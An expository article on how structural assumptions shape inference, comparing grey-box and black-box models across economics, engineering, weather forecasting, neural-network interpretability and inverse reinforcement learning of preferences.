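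One of Breiman's examples used 19 medical measurements from each of 155 hepatitis patients to predict who would survive. Logistic regression, a standard model whose form is assumed in advance, was wrong for 17.4% of patients. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong for 12.3%. Breiman also warned that very different models often fit about equally well. There are 142,506 ways to choose five explanatory variables from a list of 30, and several may come within 1% of the best fit while leading to different conclusions about which variables matter.

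In a reply printed with the paper, David Cox pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data, as when they ask how many cancers a cut in medical X-rays would prevent. He thought such predictions need some understanding of the underlying process. Bradley Efron, in another reply, objected that science aims to open black boxes, not just to use them. Breiman answered that he wanted information about the mechanism too, and that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about it.

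Breiman was right that we should test assumed models on fresh data, since poor predictions can expose a bad model of the mechanism. His answer to Efron is less convincing, because accurate predictions don't identify a good one. In O'Hagan's machine with friction, the line with the false constant predicted better than the line with the true one over most of the tested range.

### What a larger class still assumes

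A neural network does not need an assumed form for the equations, but most of the other structural assumptions remain. The modeller still chooses which variables to record and usually assumes that the system stays the same over time. In the room with unrecorded sunlight, a network given only the heating power and the outdoor temperature would be wrong in the same way as the physical equation, and its predictions would fail on dull days.

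A black-box class isn't always larger than a grey-box class. For the immersion heater, the linear black-box class has as many parameters as the grey-box class with the squared voltage, but it doesn't contain the true mechanism.

Even when the class contains the truth, the investigator still has to choose a model from it. Suppose three black-box methods learn the friction machine's curve perfectly for efforts between 0.1 and 4, and are then used to predict the work at an effort of 20, where the true value is 6.5. A nearest-neighbour method repeats the last known value and predicts 2.2. A network built from straight segments may continue its last slope, which gives 9.4. A Gaussian process with an average of zero returns to zero. The data can't support one prediction over the others, because the methods agree wherever there are data.

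The grey-box line does no better and predicts 11.3. An engineer who knew the formula for friction would get 6.5. So structure helps here only if it is approximately right at an effort of 20, and a wrong structure can be worse than a flexible curve.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem* makes the same point in general. Imagine a box with a dial that has four positions and a lamp that is on or off at each. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules connecting the dial to the lamp. An investigator tries positions 1 and 2 and finds the lamp off both times, which leaves four rules:

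| Lamp at position 3 | Lamp at position 4 | Correct guesses if the learner says "off, off" | Correct guesses if the learner says "on, on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 2 | 0 |
| Off | On | 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 0 | 2 |

Averaged over the four rules, every learner gets one guess right out of two, including one that compares several methods on held-out data before choosing. To do better than chance, a learner has to favour some rules over others, and the rules it favours have to be the ones that occur. Machine-learning researchers call this preference an *inductive bias*.

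*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of the theorem for any number k of possible outputs. If every function is equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for an on/off lamp and 90% for a dial with ten readings.

The no free lunch theorem does not show that a general-purpose learner is impossible, although people sometimes use it to argue this. The theorem assumes that every rule is equally probable. Under that assumption, the lamp at position 3 is a fair coin toss whatever happened at positions 1 and 2, so past observations give no information about later ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems occur in the world and how well they suit the learner's bias. Real problems seem to be far more orderly than randomly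 chosen functions.

Predicting the lamp at position 3 requires an assumption, whether the model is grey-box or black-box. A grey-box modeller writes much of that assumption down as an equation. In a black-box model, the assumption comes from the network's design, the training procedure and the training data, where it is harder to find and dispute.

### A prior over every program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out what it would mean for an investigator to include every possible mechanism and prefer the simple ones. The investigator considers all the computer programs that could generate the observations and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The length of the shortest program that outputs some data is the data's *Kolmogorov complexity*.

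The simplicity prior excludes no computable process, so it is misspecified only if the world does something that no program can. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to it, because it is far from uniform. It puts much of its probability on records with short descriptions, which are rare. There are so few short programs that fewer than 1 in 1,000 strings of a given length can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

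But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In an ordinary language, "always off" might take 20 bits and "off at positions 1 and 2, on afterwards" might take 35. The prior odds are then 2¹⁵, or about 33,000 to 1, in favour of "always off". Another language could have the second rule as a built-in command and need 15 bits more for the first rule than for the second, which would reverse the odds.

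The usual reply is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A program written in one language can run in another if a translator is placed in front of it, so changing languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. Solomonoff proved that, for an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, the expected squared errors of the predicted probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 times the length of the true program in bits. For a program of 1,000 bits, the limit is 347. A translator of another 1,000 bits would double that limit, but the expected squared errors would still have to approach zero.

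This reply works for predicting more of the same sequence, but not for choosing between mechanisms that agree on every observation, because the data never change the prior odds between them. For the gas-heated room, an efficiency of 1 with R = 5 and C = 2 fits exactly as well as an efficiency of 0.8 with R = 6.25 and C = 1.6. The simplicity prior would favour the first set because its numbers are shorter to write, which has no bearing on how much heat goes up the flue. A simplicity prior fails in a similar way for inferring preferences.

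No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so anyone who uses the prior has to approximate it, and the approximation adds further preferences.

### Predicting the effect of a new policy

Cox's complaint applies most strongly when someone plans to change the system. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that equations fitted to past behaviour do not reliably predict the effects of a new policy, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect.

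For example, suppose every income change in the record was permanent and households spent 90 cents of each extra dollar. The fitted equation predicts that a one-off government payment of $1,000 will raise spending by $900 this year. But if households spread a one-off gain evenly over 20 years, they will spend about $50 of it this year. More data from the same period won't correct the prediction.

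Lucas was criticising large economic models with many equations, so his critique isn't a defence of structure in general. He wanted models built from things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. The assumption that these stay the same is also structural, though it is often more plausible than a fixed spending rule.

A randomised experiment gave Todd and Wolpin an unusually good way to test this kind of model. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to serve as controls. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) fitted their model to data from the control families and to data from the other families from before the payments started, then used it to predict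 the effects of the payments. The final version of the paper appeared in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

No family in the data used for fitting had received a subsidy, so a black-box model could not have learned its effect from those data. In Todd and Wolpin's model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, works or stays at home. They assumed that a subsidy of 100 pesos makes up for 100 pesos of the wages a family gives up by sending a child to school. Because children's wages varied, they could estimate from the data how strongly attendance responds to the cost of schooling.

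The predicted attendance of subsidised children aged 6 to 11 was 97.1%, compared with an observed 98.5% for boys and 98.7% for girls. For ages 12 to 15 it was 74.9% for girls and 77.1% for boys, compared with 74.4% and 76.3%. The errors were larger in narrower age groups:

| Subsidised children | Observed attendance | Predicted attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–13 | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| Boys aged 12–13 | 89.4% | 87.6% |
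| Girls aged 14–15 | 57.3% | 51.3% |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 61.2% | 65.6% |

The girls' figures aren't quite consistent, because predictions that are at least 1.2 points too low in both age groups can't be half a point too high overall.

Attendance is also a weak test of the model, since most of these children would have gone to school without the subsidy. The effect of the subsidy is the difference between attendance with it and without it. Todd and Wolpin report that for ages 12 to 15 the model's predictions *without* the subsidy tended to be a few percentage points too low. If the predictions with the subsidy were about right, the model must have overestimated the effect by a few points. The prediction is still impressive, because nobody in the data had experienced the policy.

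The key assumption may still be false. Estimates that use data from after the payments began suggest that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in children's wages would have. The model also overestimated the average wage of working girls by 28%. It had enough of the right structure to make its one successful prediction, but that success doesn't show that every part of the model is correct.

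Other tests of this kind have had mixed results. Todd and Wolpin cite a study in which a structural model predicted how many workers would accept a retirement bonus better than a conventional statistical model did. In another, on young men's occupations, the structural model forecast white-collar employment better but blue-collar employment worse.

### The Silverbox

Engineers can compare grey-box and black-box models more directly by fitting both to the same device. A popular test case is the Silverbox, an electronic circuit that behaves like a weight on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. Noël and Schoukens (2018), in *Grey-box State-space Identification of Nonlinear Mechanical Vibrations*, assumed that the nonlinear part of the force depends only on the measured displacement y, through y² and y³. Their model had 13 parameters. An earlier black-box model, which allowed every product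 of its hidden variables and the input up to the third degree, had 37.

On fresh data of the same kind, the two models had similar errors. The grey-box error was about 0.001 volts, for an output of 0.16 volts. The grey-box search reached its best model in one step, while the black-box search took 33. Noël and Schoukens could also convert the grey-box parameters into the properties of the spring. Over 50 repetitions with different inputs, the coefficient of y³ varied by only 0.18%.

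In another test, the input grew stronger until the circuit went beyond the range used for fitting. Two black-box models had slightly lower errors in this test because the grey-box model failed to follow the response outside that range. An assumed structure doesn't guarantee good extrapolation, even for a circuit designed with a particular equation in mind. The designers had intended a pure y³ spring, but earlier measurements revealed the asymmetry represented by y².

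Noël and Schoukens also tested a steel beam, using a grey-box model with 35 parameters and a black-box model with 99. The errors were again similar at most frequencies, but near the beam's resonance the grey-box error was 5 decibels higher, or about 1.8 times as large. The grey-box search took 12 steps and the black-box search took 806.

### Models trained on other systems

A *time-series foundation model* is a newer kind of black box. It is a large network that has been trained on a huge collection of records and can forecast a new one without being fitted to it. Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, tested whether such models can predict how the output would change if the future input were different.

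Won simulated several kinds of machine, so the true answer was known. Each model received 1,024 readings of the input and output, followed by two alternative future inputs. An error of 0 means the model predicted the difference between the two outcomes exactly, and an error of 1 is as bad as predicting no difference.

| Simulated system | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 after extra training | Best conventional black box | Grey box with the true equations |
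|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring that stiffens | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Curve between two linear blocks | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Spring with dry friction | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The last column isn't a fair comparison, because Won gave the grey-box models the true equations and left only the constants to estimate. Won describes these results as a bound, not as the score of a competing method. They show how valuable correct structure is, but not how well a grey-box model with a slightly wrong equation would have done.

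Two other foundation models, Google's TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, had errors of about 1.00 on every system. By default, TimesFM-2.5 relates the output only to the input at the same moment, so it can't represent a machine that responds with a delay. This is a very strong structural assumption in a model that people would call a black box. When Won also supplied 32 past values of the input, the model began to use the input but was still much less accurate than conventional methods.

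Amazon's Chronos-2 did use past inputs, but it predicted only 33% to 80% of the true effect. Won then trained it for 26 minutes on 3,000 simulated machines. The second column of errors in the table is for the retrained model, which beat the conventional black boxes on two of the three systems, including the one with dry friction, which was not among the training machines.

The retrained network's relative advantage was even larger when the record was uninformative. When the past input was a single steady oscillation, a conventional linear model had an error of 0.78 on a simple delayed system, compared with 0.23 for the retrained network. The record couldn't determine how the system would respond to other inputs, so the network relied on what similar machines had done, where a grey-box modeller would rely on an equation.

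This experience can be wrong for the system at hand, just as an equation can. On measurements from the real Silverbox, the extra training raised the forecasting error from 0.54 to 0.63, while a conventional nonlinear model reached 0.04. The Silverbox completes an oscillation in about nine readings, but the machines in the training data took between 10 and 60. When Won resampled the record so that each oscillation spanned three times as many readings, the retrained network's error fell to 0.27. The training data had acted partly as a model class with undocumented limits.

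### Weather records

Weather forecasting is the largest comparison of the two approaches. Physical models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, with approximations for small-scale processes such as clouds. Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, and they now usually forecast ordinary days better. Physical models should do better on record-breaking weather, because their equations don't change when the weather goes beyond past records.

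*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) seemed to confirm this. The paper compared three learned models with HRES, the European weather centre ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. It used 162,751 cases from 2020 in which the temperature at a grid point exceeded the local record for the month, and smaller numbers of cold and wind records. HRES had lower errors on all three kinds of record at almost every forecast range. The learned models underestimated record heat, and the further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

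Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The three learned models each give a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 40 °C and tomorrow will be either 38 °C or 42 °C with equal probability, the best forecast by squared error is 40 °C. Judged only on the days when the record fell, this optimal forecast is always 2 °C too low. HRES simulates a single future, so it doesn't average in this way.

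A fairer comparison uses *ensembles*, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical one for land temperatures in 2022. The first two columns of figures are improvements over the physical ensemble three days ahead, and the last covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead:

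| Ensemble | All temperatures | Whether a heat record falls | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, with a statistical correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast (learned) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The second row shows a simple grey-box remedy. Wessel and colleagues used past errors to adjust the average and spread of the physical forecasts. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the learned ones, but partly because it predicted too many.

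In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four learned ensembles with a physical one. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles did 18% to 34% better on a score for heat beyond the local record. When the threshold was raised above the record by twice the year-to-year standard deviation of the calendar month's highest temperature, their advantage grew to 55–62%. But only 28 cases passed this higher threshold, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, because the physical ensemble had given these extremes about eight times the probability that their frequency justified. When the extremes did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physical ensemble's.

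The learned models do less well on wind. One small model, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse than the physical ensemble on wind records two days ahead, and two of the others lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at ten days. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split for tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak and further from the reference than the physical ensemble's.

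Hybrids have been tested less on records. NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for the remaining processes. Wessel and colleagues found that it also beat the physical ensemble on extreme heat. They could test it only on a coarse grid and at a height of about 1.5 kilometres, where temperature is easier to predict, so its results can't be ranked against those in the table.

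The rankings also depend on what counts as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's own analysis as their main reference. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, another ECMWF reconstruction of past weather, the physical ensemble was better at predicting whether records would be broken at midnight GMT. Only 51% of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in ECMWF's analysis, and only 40% of those in the analysis were also in ERA5. The learned ensembles were better again, by 7% to 19%, when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

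The claim that learned models fail beyond the record no longer holds for heat. But these tests are not as far outside the training data as they sound. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on the whole globe has Madrid in its training data. Zhang and colleagues cite a harder case, in which a learned model forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included such storms.

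The learned models also depend a good deal on physics, even though their networks don't include the physical equations. Their main training data, ERA5, come from a physical model that fills the gaps between observations, and most of them still start each forecast from a physical model's estimate of the current weather.

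## Comparison with white-box inference: does seeing the mechanism settle its meaning?

One argument, which grew out of attempts to work out what people want, is that even a complete description of a mechanism leaves open what its parts mean. If so, an investigator who can open a system up and see how its parts are connected still needs structural assumptions to interpret them.

### From behaviour to mechanism to meaning

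Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a machine can be given an extra calculation whose result it immediately deletes, without changing its behaviour. Opening the machine reveals this idle part, but not what the other parts mean. Suppose an investigator has the complete program of a robot that sometimes takes an umbrella. The program stores two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, and the robot takes the umbrella whenever x·y is more than 0.1. Currently, x is 0.4 and y is 0.5. On a scale where the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella is 0.1, the robot could expect rain with a probability of 40% and rate getting wet as 0.5, or expect rain with a probability of 50% and rate getting wet as 0.4. Both readings fit the rule equally well, because x and y play the same role in it.

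A preference for simple hypotheses helps to infer a mechanism from behaviour, but not to infer what the mechanism means. A simplicity prior favours the program without the idle calculation, because that program is shorter. It doesn't favour either reading of the robot, because the program is the same length under both. The labels "belief" and "preference" therefore need their own structural assumptions.

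*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's complete behaviour, so nobody can deduce them from behaviour alone. Similarly, x and y determine x·y but can't be recovered from it alone.

The premise about simplicity is too generous, because simplicity can also favour the wrong mechanism, as it could in the gas-heated room. This doesn't weaken the argument, because someone who can see the mechanism doesn't need simplicity to find it.

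### When one part does all the work

Simplicity can also favour an absurd answer. Suppose the investigator requires the robot to have a belief module and a preference module that feed into a module that chooses the action. The belief and preference modules could then be wires that pass sensor readings along, with the rest of the program inside the action module. The robot would behave exactly as before, and the description would be slightly shorter, because it wouldn't have to specify where the modules begin and end. But on this reading the robot doesn't want anything in particular. A theorem on planners and reward functions is a formal version of the same point.

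The proposed remedy is to use richer concepts, which fewer things can satisfy. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so if x moves whenever the barometer does and y has been 0.5 for a year, x is probably the belief. With people, an investigator could add that shouting and a red face usually mean anger, or that a sudden change in someone's values often comes with a personal crisis. The investigator has to supply these rules because they aren't part of the mechanism.

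The rules can also be wrong. Hunger comes and goes within hours, while the belief that Paris is in France can last a lifetime, so an investigator who looked only at how quickly a state changes would classify hunger as a belief. Combining several rules should make these mistakes rarer, but nobody knows how many it would take. A few might be enough to sort a human brain into recognisable parts, or beliefs, preferences and biases might be so entangled that even a long list of examples could not separate them.

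### Two objections

One objection is that preferences may be a summary that an observer calculates from the mechanism, rather than part of it. For example, an observer could define the robot's caution as how many times worse it rates getting wet than carrying an umbrella. This is 0.5/0.1 = 5, although the program doesn't store a 5 anywhere. But the observer's formula then seems to be another model with labels, held in the observer's head. The original problem remains, because an observer who took x for the rating would calculate a caution of 4 from the same program.

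The other objection is that a search for the shortest description might find preferences even if it isn't designed to look for them. A well-organised program is often shorter than a badly organised one because it can reuse its parts, and marking the boundaries between them adds little length. For instance, someone who has described two hockey teams' aims separately from their tactics needs to change only the aims when the teams switch ends.

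The reply is that the division that shortens a program most need not be the one between preferences and everything else. People find that division natural because they already have a theory of how minds work, and a learner without that theory might divide the same brain differently. The objection still weakens the claim that simplicity favours absurd labels, at least for agents that pursue the same aim in many settings. Whether the shortest division matches the human one is an empirical question.

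### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation that reproduced all 3,510 of its transistors and gave the voltage on every wire. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

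For one of the methods, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors perform simple general functions, like helping to add two numbers, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specific to that game.

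Recording the chip's activity was misleading too. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influences between regions correctly found that the registers, which are small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But when the chip ran the game Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

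Jonas and Kording knew that a satisfying answer would describe how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to change the numbers in its registers. None of the methods came close to this description. They remark that testing the right structure would be reasonably easy if someone had a way of hypothesising it, which is also the reason for using grey-box models.

The study supports the argument about labels less strongly than it may seem to. It shows that some popular methods failed on a chip that was only starting up three games, but not that the wiring is insufficient to determine the right description. An engineer with the same wiring diagram could find the adders and confirm that they add, but only because she already knows what an adder is.

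### Counting the explanations of a small network

Neural networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can list every explanation of a very small one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks to compute simple logical functions, including XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several programs can compute XOR. One works out "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true.

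| A | B | "A or B" | "A and B" | "A but not B" | "B but not A" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The programs produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so looking inside the network might show which one it uses. Méloux and colleagues used two methods to search a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

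One search found 85 *circuits*, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates without contradicting the neurons' activity, or 45,543 across all the circuits.

The other search started from two candidate programs and looked for where in the network each could be. The researchers tested each placement with *interchange interventions*, which involve running the network on one input, copying the activity of some neurons into a run on another input, and checking whether the output changes as the program predicts. In all, 159 placements passed every test, including placements of both programs.

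When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but using more than four functions did not clearly reduce it further.

The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a list of every working circuit will include some that differ by a single connection. But two incompatible explanations are enough to show that the tests don't determine the answer. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem either, and Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network turns one minimal explanation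 into another. Any preference that the symmetry leaves unchanged must rate the two equally.

### Groups of neurons in language models

These networks are tiny, and larger ones might have fewer explanations for each behaviour. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three language models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer, in this case Simba. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the correct one. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

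Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preferred answer. So often neither the full group nor any particular part of it was necessary. Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer had been low, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

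Another of Yavuz's experiments bears more directly on labels. A smaller model had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had taken for other countries, the answer hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so although the model relied on them, they could hardly have stored which city was the capital.

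### Choosing which maps to allow

The variables of a program often don't correspond to single neurons, so researchers use a *map* that translates the network's internal activity into the program's variables and back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Such a map resembles the change of hidden coordinates in a linear black-box model.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed the restriction and allowed any invertible map within each layer. They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, every program for a task then matches every network that performs the task, and passes every interchange intervention. The main conditions are that the network is large enough for the program, that each layer's activity still determines the input, and that some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each output.

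Roughly, if the network's activity determines the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and calculate the values that the program's variables would have. After a swap, it can translate the new values into a pattern of activity that produces the output the program predicts. The map is then performing the program's computation itself, so the match is very little evidence about the network.

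Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate program checks the order of the names and picks the one that should come next. With a flexible map, language models with random weights passed 100% of the interchange tests, although they couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the match came close to perfect only after the language models had been trained. This suggests linear maps reveal something real, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify that intuition formally.

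Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem, arguing that, on a naive definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that the new theorem is a stronger version of this result. They define running a program relative to a chosen class of maps, and are willing to count even contrived maps because these still show how to control the network in principle. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases.

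Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and says whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two results, we can predict that she will also succeed with arrows pointing up or down. A contrived map fitted to the original pictures gives no reason to expect this. Similarly, when Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names it had not been trained on, it no longer matched the program well.

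New cases therefore expose some bad maps, but the researcher still has to choose which maps to try, which is again a choice of model class. Each member of the class is a program together with a permitted map, and the search returns the pair that best predicts the effects of the interventions. In earlier work on the picture task, Geiger and others found no match when each variable had to be a set of neurons, but found one when they allowed rotations. The researcher may miss the program that the network uses if the class is too narrow, but every program fits if it is too wide, just as every value of a physical parameter can fit when a hybrid model contains a flexible enough neural network.

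### What full access does settle

Access to the interior is still useful, because it can distinguish mechanisms that behave identically. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks with the same relationship between input and output at a chosen delay. In one, the units feed back into each other, while the other is a simple chain. No number of tests of the output at that delay could tell them apart. An investigator who recorded one interior unit could expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and one who recorded all four units could expect the same odds after about four.

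Interventions also establish what changing a part does. Removing a particular transistor does stop Donkey Kong from starting, and the only mistake is calling it a Donkey Kong transistor. With a method from He and colleagues, researchers can make such causal claims with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. They studied *attention heads*, the components of a language model that move information between words. A typical claim was that copying the outputs of at most two heads from one prompt to another would switch the model's answer more than 90% of the time.

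He and colleagues tested 223 claims of this kind in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220. Each confirmation took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. In some cases they also ruled out every smaller set of heads. To recall countries' capitals, for instance, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads. A smaller and a larger related model each needed exactly three, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

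The answer can be unique once the researcher has fixed the question precisely. In each of five copies of the language model GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting point, exactly one pair of heads passed the 90% threshold on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. But the researchers chose heads as the units and 90% as the threshold. When they raised the threshold to 95%, some of the models needed three heads.

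## Inferring beliefs and preferences from behaviour

When the system under study is a person or another agent, the hidden mechanism includes what it believes and wants. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. A *reward function* states in numbers how much the agent wants each outcome or action. A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes the agent's biases. With p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy,

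p(R) = π

The investigator observes only the agent's behaviour, π. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the investigator assumes a planner and looks for the reward function that would make this planner produce the observed actions. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and derives behaviour.) This is grey-box modelling, with the planner as the main structural assumption and the rewards as the parameters.

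### One lunch, three explanations

Suppose Ana can have soup or salad for lunch, and takes the soup.

| Planner | Reward for soup | Reward for salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes what it wants most | 1 | 0 | Soup |
| Anti-rational: takes what it wants least | −1 | 0 | Soup |
| Indifferent: takes soup whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Soup |

Observing more of Ana's lunches doesn't show which explanation is true. If she also takes salad over bread, the anti-rational explanation needs only a higher reward for bread than for salad. An agent that wants the opposite of what Ana seems to want, and always does the opposite of what it wants, will make the same choices as a rational Ana at every meal. The explanations differ in practice only when someone else has to choose for her, because a host should serve soup, salad or either, depending on which explanation is true.

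Beliefs allow further explanations of an action, because opposite preferences can lead to the same action when paired with opposite beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which Bob can beat only with four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, judging by the cards, that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens.

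### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Their proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So even someone who knew what Ana would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function without assuming something about her planner.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Adding 5 to every reward changes nothing that matters. An investigator who knows the agent is rational can resolve some other ambiguities by watching it in more environments, but that doesn't help here, because the definition of π already covers all environments.

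The possible harm is large. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an assistant orders Ana's lunch without knowing her reward function. If it orders soup when soup is worth −1 and salad is worth 1, she loses 2 compared with the best order. It can limit the expected loss to 1 by flipping a coin. A theorem by Everitt and others, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem, shows that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss.

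### Why simplicity does not settle it

A preference for simple hypotheses usually gets a learner past results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it fails here, because some absurd explanations are also very simple. Three of them fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows the policy regardless of reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |
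| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |

The absurd pairs above are also simple. Suppose the shortest program that specifies a planner and reward function fitting Ana takes a million bits. It might take another 50 bits to apply the planner to the rewards and get her policy, and another 100 to turn that policy into one of the rows above. Each absurd pair then takes at most 1,000,150 bits. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule them out.

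Reversing both signs in the true pair gives another pair, in which Ana wants the opposite of what she actually wants and chooses whatever gives her the least of it. This pair takes about as many bits to write as the true one, because a search for the smallest number is as short as a search for the largest, and changing the signs in a list of rewards doesn't lengthen it.

One weak point is the choice of programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true planner-reward pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for steps like applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both. This is sensible, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

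The other weak point is more serious. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so a difference of 150 bits matters even beside a million. If the true pair were the shortest by 150 bits, the prior would favour it over the absurd pairs by 2¹⁵⁰ to 1. The argument therefore also depends on the true pair being well above the minimum length, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture.

They support it with evidence that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to include such details. They also argue that a reasonable decomposition contains information that the policy lacks, because people from different cultures, or the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational.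 They note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences and haven't found one.

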